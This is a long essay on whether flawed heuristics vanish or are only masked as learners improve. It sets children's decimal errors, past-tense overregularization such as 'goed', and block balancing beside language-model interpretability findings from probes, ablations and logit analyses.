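# Do flawed heuristics vanish with scale or merely get masked?

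## What it would mean for a heuristic to vanish or to be masked

A heuristic is a simple rule that gives the right answer in common cases and a wrong one in other, identifiable cases. Schoolchildren new to decimals, for example, judge 1.45 to be larger than 1.5 because they know from whole numbers that more digits make a larger number. Most of them later get such pairs right. The digit rule may then have vanished, or it may be masked, meaning that it is still at work in the child's mind but something stronger overrules it. Similarly, as language models grow, many of their simple errors disappear from test scores, but the scores alone don't show whether the rules behind those errors have vanished or been masked.

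Children's response times offer a clue to whether a heuristic has vanished or been masked. In *Inhibitory control and decimal number comparison in school-aged children*, Roell, Viarouge and colleagues (2017) timed 24 French seventh graders as they compared decimals. The children chose correctly 89% of the time when the smaller number had more digits, against 98% when both numbers had equally many. After a conflicting pair such as 4.5 and 4.233, they took 79 milliseconds longer over an easy pair such as 7.899 and 7.4, where the rule that more digits means a larger number gives the right answer, than they did after a neutral pair. Roell and colleagues infer that the children had just suppressed the rule and needed a moment to use it again. It is less certain exactly what they suppressed. Decimal pairs also slowed the children when the next task was to judge which of two lines was longer, so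 they may have been partly suppressing a response to the number's printed length.

A language model can make a similar mistake. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, always called 9.11 larger than 9.8 when the prompt had a question-and-answer layout, but never did so in a plainer layout. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) traces such errors to the way models read numbers in pieces, because 9.11 is split into 9, a point and 11, and 11 is larger than 8. That cannot be the whole explanation if the pieces are the same in both layouts. Sandoval's result is narrow. Three of the five number pairs tested produced no error in either layout, and the 1,000 repetitions add little because Sandoval ran the model with its randomness turned off. Still, the model could make the comparison correctly in one layout even though it failed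 in the other.

### Why simple rules come first

At each position in a text, a language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a raw score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its calculations, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Training does not specify how the model should reach its prediction.

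Scale means the number of parameters, the amount of training data, or the training compute, which is the total computation used in training. Developers usually increase all three together, but their effects can differ. On some tasks, larger models do worse than smaller ones, a pattern known as inverse scaling.

Often several rules would predict the same text. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) lists remembered phrases, sentence templates and associations with a topic among them, and argues that a model with a low prediction error has taken the easiest one available. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a formula for when that changes. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, in which a rule costs

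L + N × D

bits. L is the length of the rule itself, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per example that the rule's imperfect predictions cost.

Suppose a shortcut has L = 100 and D = 0.5, while a fuller rule has L = 1,000 and D = 0.1. With 1,000 examples, the shortcut needs fewer bits, 600 against 1,100. With 10,000 examples, it needs 5,100 bits and the fuller rule only 2,000. The switch comes at 2,250 examples. Marty and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits in which color was an easy but unreliable cue, and the networks changed cues in the order the theory predicts. The theory also allows a learner with still more data to drop a dependable rule for a more complex one that exploits peculiarities of its training environments. It predicts only which rule wins, so the parameters that computed the losing rule might remain in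 the network.

People show the same preference for simple rules. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, had 207 people sort eight pictures of bugs into good and bad. A rule based on a single feature worked for six of the pictures, and the other two were exceptions. Participants who saw rule cases and exceptions mixed from the start sorted only 44% of the exceptions correctly in the first block of trials, below the 50% expected from guessing, so they were applying the rule where it failed. Small networks that received the same sequences of pictures also tended to learn the rule before the exceptions. Rubruck and colleagues' explanation for the difficulty of learning more than the rule is that once a network has stopped responding to a feature, errors involving that feature produce only weak corrections.

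### Removal, narrowing and masking

When an error stops, the heuristic behind it can have met one of three fates.

- Removal: the mechanism that computed the heuristic no longer exists, or no longer affects any output.
- Narrowing: the mechanism survives, but the learner applies it only where it gives right answers.
- Masking: the mechanism still pushes toward the wrong answer, and something stronger outweighs it in some contexts.

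A child whose digit rule has narrowed applies it when comparing 145 and 15 but not when comparing 1.45 and 1.5. If the rule is masked, the child is still inclined to choose 1.45 every time but overrides that inclination. The same two possibilities apply to a child who stops saying "goed" for "went".

Something close to removal does occur in networks. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which a part of the network that had memorized answers gradually gave way to one that computed them. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) reports a case that looks more like masking. Models were given sentences in which Mary and John go to a store, cut off after "John gave a drink to". The right continuation is Mary, the name that appears only once. Early in training, a model with 160 million parameters gave John a logit 0.75 higher than Mary's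 on average, and it ranked Mary above John in only 32% of sentences. By the end of training, Mary's logit was 3.79 higher than John's.

Dahiya and Blondin traced the early errors partly to attention heads, components that carry information from one position in a text to another. These heads were copying the repeated name, John. A different head later learned to lower John's logit, and when they neutralized it in the finished model, Mary's logit lead shrank by 2.66. The pull toward John also seems to have survived. Scrambling what the network had stored at the first "John" shifted the logits toward Mary by 2.15 at the model's worst point and by 2.08 at the end of training. But scrambling destroys everything stored at that position, so this result cannot show that the original copying heads were still responsible.

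### Why accuracy cannot tell them apart

When a question has one right answer and one tempting wrong one, a model gives the right answer with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. In model A, a heuristic adds 3 to the wrong answer's logit and a correct rule adds 5 to the right answer's, so d is 2 and the model is correct 88% of the time. Model B has no heuristic, and its correct rule adds only 2 to the right answer's logit, so it is also correct 88% of the time. Testing both models on more questions of this kind would not distinguish them.

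When the question appears in an unfamiliar context, the rule's signal falls to 40% of its strength in both models. In A, the rule now adds 2 to the right side and the heuristic still adds 3 to the wrong side, so the net is −1 and A answers correctly 27% of the time. B's net drops to +0.8, and it answers correctly 69% of the time.

A hypothetical model C illustrates narrowing. Its rule has a weight of 2, and its heuristic has a weight of 3 but acts only where it agrees with the rule.

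| | Heuristic wrong | Heuristic right | Heuristic wrong, rule at 40% | Heuristic wrong and switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (masking) | +2 (88%) | +8 (over 99.9%) | −1 (27%) | +5 (99%) |
| B (removal) | +2 (88%) | +2 (88%) | +0.8 (69%) | +2 (88%) |
| C (narrowing) | +2 (88%) | +5 (99%) | +0.8 (69%), or −2.2 (10%) if the restriction fails | +2 (88%) |

A and C both score near 100% on easy questions, where the heuristic is right, so these questions distinguish B from the other two but hardly distinguish A from C. Narrowing is safe only while the restriction holds.

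Real networks can differ in this hidden way. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks to classify strings of parentheses. The training data fitted two rules equally well, one checking that opening and closing parentheses are equal in number and the other checking that they nest properly. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings like those in training. On strings where the rules disagree, such as ")(", some networks followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A small group went by the first symbol alone.

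That last heuristic misjudges half of the negative examples in the familiar data, so these networks cannot have relied on it there. Li and colleagues suspect that it is left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. That would be masking, though the evidence is indirect. The heuristic took over only in one-layer networks trained without weight decay, which continually shrinks parameters unless training restores them. Pan and colleagues also name weight decay as one cause of networks replacing memorized answers. So whether an old heuristic vanishes may depend on how developers train a network as well as on its scale.

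### Evidence that can separate the outcomes

With people, researchers can limit the time they have to respond. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people practiced a set of responses for four days and then learned that some had changed. The old responses came back when people had to hurry, but with more than 600 milliseconds to respond, those who had practiced for days did no worse than those who had barely practiced.

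But the wrong kind of test may fail to bring back an old response that is still there. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, gave two groups the same six days of training. One group then had to switch responses, and it gave its old responses 28 percentage points less often with the most time to prepare than with the least. The other group had to withhold responses that no longer earned anything. Extra time did not make those responses rarer, though an index that corrected for how readily people responded at all did fall a little.

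For models, the simplest tool is a minimal pair, two test items that differ in one fact that changes the right answer. "1.45 or 1.5?" and "1.55 or 1.5?" are an example. The digit rule picks the longer number both times, so a learner who relies on it must fail one of them. Passing both shows that the heuristic did not decide the answers here, but any of the three fates could explain that. Logits provide more information than answers do. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the second "John" with a new name in a prompt to a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Early in training, the edit shifted the model's output toward "Mary" by 0.46 logits, and at the end it shifted the output away from "Mary" by 4.08. The repetition clearly mattered in both cases, but editing the input cannot show which part of the network used it.

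Researchers can also vary the strength of a cue, such as by adding digits to the smaller decimal or changing the distance in a question about walking or driving to a car wash. Halving the heuristic's strength in model A would raise the correct answer's lead from 2 to 3.5, while model B would not change. A lack of effect is harder to interpret, because the correct rule may be so far ahead that no available cue changes the answer. A strong effect doesn't identify the mechanism either. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) studies which cues sway models when they compare two entities, but it covers only the models' outputs.

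A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. A probe of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct identified the right answer for 95% of pairs, while the model itself gave it for 55%. A model can therefore contain information that does not determine its answer, so finding the answer a heuristic would give inside a model does not show that the heuristic still affects the output. A failed probe does not prove that the heuristic is gone either, since the network may hold the information in a form too complex for a simple classifier to read.

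Ablation tests for an effect directly by switching off part of a network and seeing what changes. Switching off the heuristic in model A would raise its lead from 2 to 5, while model B would have no heuristic to switch off. In real networks, the result is harder to interpret because the remaining parts react to the ablation. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated heads that retrieve the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, and compared models after removing contributions worth 0.5 logits. In a model with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network made up the entire loss. In one with 12 billion, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits remained lost. An ablation that changes nothing in a small model is therefore poor evidence that the part contributed nothing, and a larger effect in a big model need not mean that the part contributes more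 there.

Li and colleagues also found that switching off a head had effects on familiar strings that were only weakly related to its effects on unfamiliar ones. Some heads that tracked nesting worked against the nesting rule, even though their presence helped to predict that a network would follow it. Internal evidence can still predict errors. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports that, across five tasks, features with a causal role in a model's answers predicted its correctness in unfamiliar settings better than features without one.

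### Children and model series

Comparing a growing child to a series of larger and larger models treats differences between separately trained networks as if they were changes within one learner. But each model is trained from scratch, so a large model that doesn't make a small model's error may have overcome it during training or may never have made it.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that even broad findings about a network can change with the random numbers that set its starting state. The Pythia models, which Dahiya and Blondin used, as did Gupta and colleagues, remove one source of difference between sizes because they all learned from the same text in the same order. A single model at successive points in its training is a closer counterpart to a child than a set of models of different sizes, but it shows only the effect of more data and compute, since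 its number of parameters stays fixed.

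## Children who say "goed": overregularization of the past tense

Most English verbs form the past tense by adding "-ed", but about 180 form it in some other way, such as "went", "came" and "made". Young children sometimes add "-ed" to these irregular verbs too and say "goed", "comed" or "maked", an error linguists call overregularization. Parents almost never say such words, so children cannot be copying them. They must have noticed the "-ed" pattern and turned it into a heuristic, which they also apply to invented verbs. When an experimenter gives them the verb "rick", they make it "ricked".

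A child typically says "went" at first, later says "goed" some of the time, and finally says "went" again, so the share of correct forms plotted against age makes a U-shaped curve. The dip interested psychologists because it suggests that the child's knowledge is being reorganized, as Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued about children who balance blocks. Researchers had already reported in the 1960s that children use both forms side by side, though textbooks long described a middle phase in which "goed" replaces "went".

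### How often children make the error

Marcus, Pinker and colleagues (1992), in *Overregularization in Language Acquisition*, analyzed 11,521 irregular past-tense utterances from the everyday speech of 83 children. They computed each child's rate as

errors / (errors + correct irregular past forms).

Both "eated" and "ated" counted as errors. Sentences like "Yesterday I eat" did not count at all, because a child who says this has not yet tried to mark the past. The median error rate was 2.5%.

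A low average could hide a short phase of constant error. A child who made no errors for 28 months and then overregularized 96% of the time for one month would average 3.3%. To check for this, Marcus, Ullman and colleagues followed four children month by month in *Overregularization* (1990), the preprint of the study. Ages are in years and months, so 2;3 means two years and three months.

| Child | Ages recorded | Overall rate | Rate in worst month | Correct irregular forms before first error |
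|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 2;3–5;2 | 2% | 6% | 424 |
| Sarah | 2;3–5;1 | 3% | 12% | 253 |
| Eve | 1;6–2;3 | 7% | 21% | 8 |
| Abe | 2;6–5;0 | 23% | 50% | unknown, errors in first recording |

Abe was one of only three children, out of the 25 with individual transcripts, whose rates were above 8%. The other two were at 9% and 13%. Rates for individual verbs varied too. Adam used 32 irregular verbs at least ten times each and got none of them wrong more than 10% of the time, while Eve overregularized "fall" in 8 of 10 uses and Sarah overregularized "throw" in 7 of 10. Errors on a verb could also recur years later. The first verb Adam overregularized was "feel", at 2;11, and he overregularized it again in his last recording, at 5;2.

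The last column of the table bears on whether children really get worse. If a child's error rate were p from the beginning, the chance of n correct forms in a row at the start would be (1 − p)^n. For Adam, with p = 0.018 and n = 424, that chance is less than one in a thousand, and the same is true for Sarah. Eve's eight correct forms are not evidence of a decline, since a run of that length had a better than even chance of occurring anyway. The recordings of two other children were also too sparse to settle the question. The evidence for a decline is therefore strong, but it comes from two children. Adam had already produced the correct form of 15 of the 23 verbs that he later overregularized.

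The errors begin when children start marking the past reliably on regular verbs. Marcus (1996), in *Why do children say "breaked"?*, reports that Adam did so 8% of the time before his first overregularization and 73% of the time afterwards. The U-shape also depends heavily on how errors are counted, because children often leave irregular verbs unmarked before they start to overregularize. Counting "Yesterday I eat" as a mistake would make their early performance look much worse.

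Overregularization declines slowly. Marcus gives rates of 4.2% for preschoolers, 2.5% for first graders and 1% for fourth graders. Adults make the error about once in 25,000 opportunities, according to a rough estimate based on a collection of slips of the tongue.

### Blocking and retrieval failure

It is not obvious how children learn to stop, because parents seldom correct them. When Abe said of a piece of paper, "I writed on it", his father agreed and asked whether he had any more. Marcus and colleagues' answer is that children have nothing to unlearn. On their account, children and adults produce the past tense in the same way:

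1. The speaker searches memory for an irregular past form of the verb.
2. If the search succeeds, the speaker says that form, and finding it blocks the "-ed" rule.
3. If the search fails, the rule adds "-ed" to the verb.

"Walk" has no irregular past tense to recall, so the child applies the "-ed" rule and says "walked". A child who knows "went" but fails to recall it says "goed". Before the child has learned the rule, the same lapse produces "I go yesterday". Learning the rule therefore replaces one kind of mistake with another, and practice with each irregular form makes both rarer.

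Several details of the data fit this account. Of 19 children, 18 were less likely to make errors on verbs whose irregular forms their parents used more often, as expected if hearing a form strengthens the memory of it. Irregular verbs with similar-sounding irregular relatives, such as "sing" with "ring" and "drink", were also slightly less prone to error. Children also seem to know which form is right. Abe's father, Stan Kuczaj, ran experiments in which children preferred correct irregular forms to overregularized ones in 14 of 15 comparisons, and other researchers have seen children object when their parents imitate their errors.

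Adults overregularize when their memory for a form is weak. Many say "strived" because they rarely hear "strove". Hurrying has a similar effect. In an experiment by Joan Bybee and Dan Slobin, adults under time pressure had error rates of 6% to 31%, depending on the type of verb, which is higher than most children's rates in conversation. These errors resemble the return of old responses in Hardwick and colleagues' experiment, and they are good evidence that the rule remains available to people who have almost stopped misusing it.

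The -ed rule can hardly disappear, since adults need it for every regular verb and every new one. If Marcus and colleagues are right, speakers hold it back for one word after another as the irregular forms become easier to recall. This mostly narrows the rule's scope. The rule is right for about 86% of the thousand most frequent verbs, and recalling the irregular form blocks it for the rest. But this restriction depends on memory for individual words, so mastering "went" does not prevent "strived", and the error returns whenever memory fails.

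### Rules or a single network

In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland showed that a learner could overregularize without a rule. They built a small neural network with one set of units for the sounds of a verb and another for the sounds of its past tense. Training adjusted the strength of the connection between each input unit and each output unit. The network had no list of exceptions and did not distinguish regular from irregular verbs. It still produced irregular forms correctly at first, then overregularized them, then recovered.

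The dip depended on the order of training. Rumelhart and McClelland first presented the ten most frequent verbs, two of them regular, ten times each. Then they added 410 more verbs, making about 80% of the set regular, and presented the whole set another 190 times. The sudden increase in regular verbs strengthened the connections to "-ed" enough to outweigh those for the irregular forms. They justified the schedule by arguing that children learn the most frequent verbs first, that most of these are irregular, and that a child's vocabulary then grows very quickly.

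Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that children's experience does not change in this way. Children's vocabulary spurt usually comes at about 18 months, more than a year before overregularization. In samples from three of the children, regular verbs made up about half of the verb vocabulary before, during and after the errors began. Regular verbs accounted for only 20% to 30% of verb uses in parents' speech to children. Geoffrey Sampson objected that small samples miss rare verbs, which are mostly regular, so the vocabulary figures may understate the growth. Marcus and colleagues later found no link between children's errors and increases in the number or proportion of regular verbs, even with methods meant to correct for the missed verbs. Pinker and Prince also estimated that the network got only about 67% of verbs right, and noted that it made mistakes children seldom make, such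 as "pang" for the past tense of "ping".

Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman built networks with an additional layer of units and trained them on artificial verbs. They argued that the U-shape applies to individual verbs, each of which may switch between right and wrong forms several times at its own pace. Marcus and colleagues objected that a random process with a constant error rate also produces such switches. They also noted that in one of Plunkett and Marchman's simulations, the network never overregularized the verbs it had learned early, whereas Adam did. Marcus adds that a later version, from 1993, still relied on an abrupt change in training, from a slow pace that let the network learn verbs one by one to a fast pace that forced it to generalize.

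The two accounts differ on whether the regular pattern is still active when a speaker says "went". In a single network, the same connections serve regular and irregular verbs and nothing switches the regular pattern off, so the sounds of "go" may still push the output toward "-ed", masked by stronger connections that push it toward "went". With blocking, the rule contributes nothing once memory has supplied the irregular form.

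Marcus found that irregular verbs resembling many regular ones were no more prone to error than others. This counts against the kind of competition these networks involve, in which regular verbs pull similar irregular ones toward "-ed". Such competition should make children more likely to say "feeled", because "feel" resembles "heal" and "peel". He also cites the German plural ending "-s", which applies to fewer than 10% of nouns but is the default for names and borrowed words. A network that generalizes the most common pattern would have trouble learning this default.

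Michael Ramscar and colleagues propose an account without blocking, in which children continually predict what they are about to hear, and a failed prediction weakens the association that led to it. A child who expects "mouses" but hears "mice" therefore learns from the mismatch, without correction by an adult. Their model predicted, and they confirmed, that exposure to regular plurals such as "rats" makes four-year-olds overregularize more and six-year-olds less. The blocking account has trouble explaining the effect on six-year-olds, since practice with "rats" should not make "mice" easier to remember. If Ramscar and colleagues are right, the association behind "mouses" itself weakens. That would be closer to removal for that word, even though the general habit of adding "-s" survives.

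### Errors that last

Maratsos (2000) argues in *More overregularizations after all* that low overall error rates do not show that the right form blocks the wrong one. If a child got "saw" wrong 25% of the time for four weeks and never again, the error rate over three years of recordings would be less than 1%. Children soon stop getting common verbs wrong, and the hundreds of correct forms they then add to the total hide what happens to rarer verbs.

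Adam's overall overregularization rate, for example, was 3.6% by Maratsos's count, which leaves out verbs such as "put" whose past tense looks like the present. For the 22 verbs that appeared fewer than ten times in the recordings, it was 54%. Marcus and colleagues had set such verbs aside because a rate based on a few uses is unreliable. Maratsos answers that an average over 22 verbs is much more reliable than the figure for any one of them. And the recordings captured only 1% to 2% of the children's speech, so a child may have used a verb several hundred times even if it appears only nine times in the recordings.

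A high error rate for rare verbs would still be compatible with blocking if the child had not yet learned their irregular forms, but Abe's recordings help rule this out. Maratsos tracked the 15 verbs Abe used most often, each from its first correct use. Eight of them, including "eat", "go" and "make", reached an error rate of zero, but only after months in which Abe used both forms. Three showed no clear decline, including "come", which Abe overregularized in 54 of 73 uses even though he also said "came". He hardly ever overregularized three others. Only "fall" followed the course that blocking predicts, with errors nearly stopping once the correct form appeared.

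Maratsos finds that the histories of Abe's verbs were fairly orderly, though Marcus and colleagues had called them chaotic. Abe overregularized rarer verbs at higher rates, and part of the remaining variation depended on whether the vowel of the regular or the irregular form was more common in his speech. Abe may have been an unusual child, but he is also the one with the richest data.

Maslen, Theakston and colleagues (2004) collected better evidence for *A Dense Corpus Study of Past Tense and Plural Overregularization in English* by making 330 hour-long recordings of a boy they call Brian between his second and fourth birthdays. For most of that time, the recordings captured 8% to 10% of what he said and heard. Brian produced 107 overregularized verb forms and 1,263 correct ones, an error rate of 7.8%. He made no errors until he was two years and five months old, but at two years and eleven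 months the rate reached 43.5% in one set of recordings. He kept making errors on some verbs for long periods, although he had said and heard the correct forms hundreds of times. Maslen and colleagues also found that the onset and rate of his errors were related to the balance of regular and irregular verbs in his vocabulary, contrary to what Marcus and colleagues had reported.

This is only one child, but he and Abe make it hard to argue that blocking is quick and reliable in every learner. Defenders could say that a form can remain hard to retrieve even after a child has heard it hundreds of times. But the account does not specify how many times are enough, so it is compatible with almost any error and hard to test. The alternative is that both forms stay available and compete until the irregular one wins. Maratsos notes that either a mind with explicit rules or a network could work this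 way, so evidence of competition does not settle the debate about rules. It does make masking more plausible, at least while the child is learning. Counts of errors cannot show whether "-ed" still competes with "went" in an adult, because an occasional "goed" could come from a failure to retrieve "went" or from a competition that "went" happened to lose.

### What later networks do

Later networks learn the past tense far better than Rumelhart and McClelland's did. *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (Kirov and Cotterell, 2018) used a type of network developed for machine translation, which reads a verb sound by sound and then produces its past tense. The training data was about 80% of a set of 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular, and stayed the same throughout. The network got 98.9% of unfamiliar regular verbs right but only 28.6% of unfamiliar irregular ones, and all its errors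 on the irregular verbs were overregularizations such as "throwed". These errors are reasonable, since someone who has never heard "threw" has no way to know it.

The network did not show a clear U-shape across all irregular verbs, but individual verbs did switch back and forth, as Plunkett and Marchman had predicted. The network gave "clinged" after 5 passes through the training data, "clung" after 11, "clinged" again after 14 and "clung" after 18, and it changed again before settling on "clung". By the end of training it had learned 97.6% of the irregular verbs in its training data. Kirov and Cotterell could not say whether it processed regular and irregular verbs separately, so its success does not show whether "-ed" still competed with "clung" internally.

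They also reported that the network's preferences for the past tense of invented verbs matched people's slightly better than a rule-based program's did. *A Comprehensive Comparison of Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of Inflection* (Wiemerslage, Dudy and Kann, 2022) reports that a follow-up study found the network's match varied a great deal with its random starting state and was typically no better than the program's.

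In *Re-Evaluating the Evaluation of Neural Morphological Inflection Models*, Kodner, Khalifa and colleagues (2023) trained newer networks on up to 1,000 verbs from speech to children. They found no U-shape in English. The best network's error rate rose temporarily at 300 verbs, but this was because it applied irregular patterns too widely, as in "twet" for "tweeted", which children rarely do. They dismiss Kirov and Cotterell's result as oscillation, "something never reported in the developmental literature". That goes too far, because Marcus and colleagues had described several of Abe's verbs as oscillating, though small samples may explain those swings. Kodner and colleagues also trained a separate network for each vocabulary size, so they could have missed a dip within the training of one network.

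Critics remain unconvinced. Payne and Kodner (2025), in *Some innate characteristics of neural network models of morphological inflection*, conclude that today's networks still overuse irregular patterns and do not follow the same course of learning as children. These specialized networks learn only word forms, whereas language models pick up grammar in stages from ordinary text.

A much simpler experiment shows that a network can produce a U-shape without any change in its training data. Sabatelli (2026), in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, trained small networks to reproduce a wave-shaped curve that was shifted upward by 0.8 in one short stretch. The wave is the rule and the shifted stretch is the exception. A network that followed the rule in that stretch would show an average shift of 0 there, and one that had learned the exception would show 0.8. During training the shift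 rose to about 0.65, fell to 0.43 while the network was still improving on the rest of the curve, and then climbed toward 0.8.

The dip was deeper when the exceptions were rarer. It measured about 0.5 when they made up 2.5% of the training examples, and almost nothing when they made up 40%. Rarity alone does not produce the dip, since there was practically none with one of the four curves that Sabatelli tried. The result weakens the objection that a network regresses only if someone changes its training schedule. However, Sabatelli's exceptions all lie next to each other and share the same shift, which makes them more like the family of "sing" and "ring" than like "go", whose past tense has to be learned on its own. Sabatelli also measured only the networks' output, which cannot show whether the recovered networks had narrowed the rule or masked it.

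## Children balancing blocks: representational redescription

Children who learn to balance blocks get better, then worse, then better again, much as they say "went", then "goed", then "went" again. Annette Karmiloff-Smith, a psychologist who trained in Jean Piaget's laboratory in Geneva, thought both dips occur because children recode a skill they have already mastered into a more explicit form that the rest of their thinking can use, and make new mistakes along the way. She called this process representational redescription. If she was right, children succeed by different means before and after the dip, even though they would score the same on a test.

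### Blocks that do not balance in the middle

Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder reported the block experiment in *If you want to get ahead, get a theory* (1974). They asked 44 children at a Geneva state school, aged between about four and a half and nine and a half, to balance blocks across a metal rod one centimeter wide. Some blocks had evenly distributed weight and balanced at the middle. Some were visibly heavier at one end, and others looked even but had metal hidden inside one end. About a year later, the researchers retested 23 of the children. With one block already balanced on the rod, the child had to balance a second block in front of it that looked similar but had a different center of gravity. The two blocks were close to a minimal pair, since a child who went by looks alone would fail with one of them.

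Thomas and Johnson (2025), in *Karmiloff-Smith from Piaget to neuroconstructivisim*, summarize the results by age. Four- and five-year-olds worked by feel, moving a block across the rod, letting go and catching it until it stayed up. Six- and seven-year-olds believed that things balance in the middle. They kept trying that point first and made more errors than the younger children. Eight- and nine-year-olds paused to consider the block first, and some explained that the weight is sometimes the same on both sides and sometimes not.

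The belief that blocks balance at their middle is a heuristic that helps with even blocks and hurts with uneven ones. Bonawitz, van Schijndel and colleagues report in *Children balance theories and evidence in exploration, explanation, and learning* that children who hold this belief balance even blocks at the first attempt, whereas younger children need several attempts with any block. But children who hold the belief fail with uneven blocks, even after repeated attempts, because they are reluctant to move away from the middle. The dip in performance therefore appears only on uneven blocks, and a test that used only even ones would have shown steady improvement.

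Bonawitz and colleagues also sorted children by belief. They asked each child to place three uneven blocks on a post, and took hold of each block before the child could see whether it would balance. Children with no consistent belief averaged five years and two months, those who chose the middle six years and ten months, and those who moved toward the heavy end seven years and five months. But 35 of the 130 six- and seven-year-olds did not fit clearly into either the middle group or the heavy-end group. Many children may use both placements for a while, as they use both "goed" and "went".

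### Three phases

Karmiloff-Smith developed the theory most fully in 1986, from studies of how French-speaking children use words such as "the", "a" and "my". The French word "un" means both "a" and "one", so "un mouchoir" can mean "a handkerchief" or "one handkerchief". McClelland (2021), in *Representational Redescription*, uses this example to explain the phases:

1. The child says "un mouchoir" correctly for both meanings. The knowledge is implicit, which means that the child can use it but cannot examine it.
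2. The child starts to compare the two uses, without being aware of doing so, and may say "un de mouchoir" for "one handkerchief" to set it apart from "a handkerchief". This is an error in French.
3. The child drops the extra word and sounds the same as in the first phase. The knowledge behind the words is now different, and the child can potentially become conscious of it and plan with it.

With the blocks, the phases correspond to balancing by feel, insisting on balancing each block at its middle, and considering the weight. Karmiloff-Smith did not tie them to particular ages. She thought children go through them separately for each skill, and the 1974 study had found signs of this. Some children tested a theory when balancing blocks but just tried to get the job done when building a toy railway, while others did the reverse.

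Two of her claims bear on whether heuristics vanish. The first is that children begin to recode what they know after they succeed. Piaget held that children advance largely because they meet contradictions, but a five-year-old who can balance every block by feel has no failure to correct. A later drop in performance can be a sign of progress, because the child has begun to look for a principle that covers all the blocks.

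Her second claim is that behavior in the first and third phases looks alike but rests on different representations. In the French studies, children chose the right word by the age of four or five. They began to stop and correct themselves mid-sentence only later, and could explain their choices later still. One child of eight years and four months explained that they had said "the book" because there was only one book among the objects. Counting correct words would not distinguish this child from a five-year-old.

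An unusual request can reveal such a difference. Karmiloff-Smith asked eight children aged four to six, all of whom could draw a person, to draw a man with two heads. Seven of them laboriously drew two bodies as well, as if they could only repeat the whole routine. In her later work on developmental disorders, she argued that people with and without a disorder may likewise do the same thing by quite different processes (Elman, Tyler and Johnson, 2018, *Annette Dionne Karmiloff-Smith*).

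The theory explains less about what happens to the belief that blocks balance at their middle. A child who attends only to weight will also place an evenly weighted block at its middle, so a child who balances both even and uneven blocks may have lost the belief, narrowed its scope, or masked it. Some childhood intuitions persist in adults, so we cannot assume that the belief disappears.

### What starts the recoding

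Luca Bonatti objected that the theory does not explain what drives the change. The claim that mastery triggers recoding explains when recoding begins, but not what does the recoding or why people never become able to explain many things they do well.

Spensley (1995), in *Representational Redescription and the Development of Cognitive Flexibility*, tested the theory with new drawing and block-balancing studies and rejected much of it, including the claim that stable success drives further development. Spensley kept the idea that flexibility depends on how a child represents a task. But in Spensley's account, children form new representations of their behavior and surroundings, and no internal process works directly on the old ones.

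Failure clearly matters for giving up the belief that blocks balance at their middle. Bonawitz and colleagues used a hidden magnet to make an uneven block balance either at its middle or toward its heavy end. Children explored the block more when its position contradicted their belief, and they were more likely to say the magnet was holding it up. When there was no magnet to explain the result, they changed their predictions. Karmiloff-Smith could accept this, since her claim about success covers only how children form the belief.

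Even there, a simpler explanation could be that many everyday objects do balance at the middle, so a learner who prefers simple rules could have learned this one from experience, without recoding anything. The dip fits Karmiloff-Smith's theory but is weak evidence for it. Children master a skill, then correct themselves, and then explain it. That order is better evidence, though explaining might come last only because it is harder.

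The theory is also hard to test because its central term is loosely defined. Briskey, Greidanus Romaneli and colleagues (2017) complain in *Understanding the U-Shaped Curve* that researchers who use it have been inconsistent about what it means for a representation to change.

### Networks and the balance scale

The dispute over whether neural networks could do what children do turned on a related task. Robert Siegler showed children a scale with weights at various distances from the pivot and asked which side would go down. In 1976 he described four rules that children follow as they improve:

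1. Choose the side with more weights.
2. Do the same, but compare distances if the weights are equal.
3. Always consider both weight and distance, and muddle through when they conflict.
4. Multiply weight by distance on each side and compare the results.

Suppose there are three weights at distance 2 on the left and two weights at distance 4 on the right. Weight times distance is 6 on the left and 8 on the right, so the right side goes down, but a child using the first or second rule will choose the left.

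McClelland trained a small network on examples of such problems, without giving it any rules, and it developed in much the same way, responding first to weight alone and later to distance as well. When he presented the work at Oxford in 1987, Karmiloff-Smith told him that it might explain the implicit part of children's knowledge but left out the redescription, which mattered more to her. She and the philosopher Andy Clark published the argument in 1993. They wrote that a network's learning ends with implicit knowledge, whereas a child then begins to redescribe that knowledge. The network can solve balance problems, but it cannot treat its own solution as something to inspect or alter.

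Clark and Karmiloff-Smith suggested that a system could copy a trained network, remove the copy's least important units and keep both versions, a proposal Abrahamsen (1993) discusses in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*. The copy would be easier to manipulate and might generalize better, while the original would remain better suited to the cases it had learned from. The old mechanism would survive beside its replacement, and the system would use whichever suited the task. Nobody had built such a system, and Abrahamsen thought that children might not need new representations at all. A child who can suddenly draw a man without a left leg may have gained access to the parts of an existing drawing routine, in which case the behavior changed without any change to the old mechanism.

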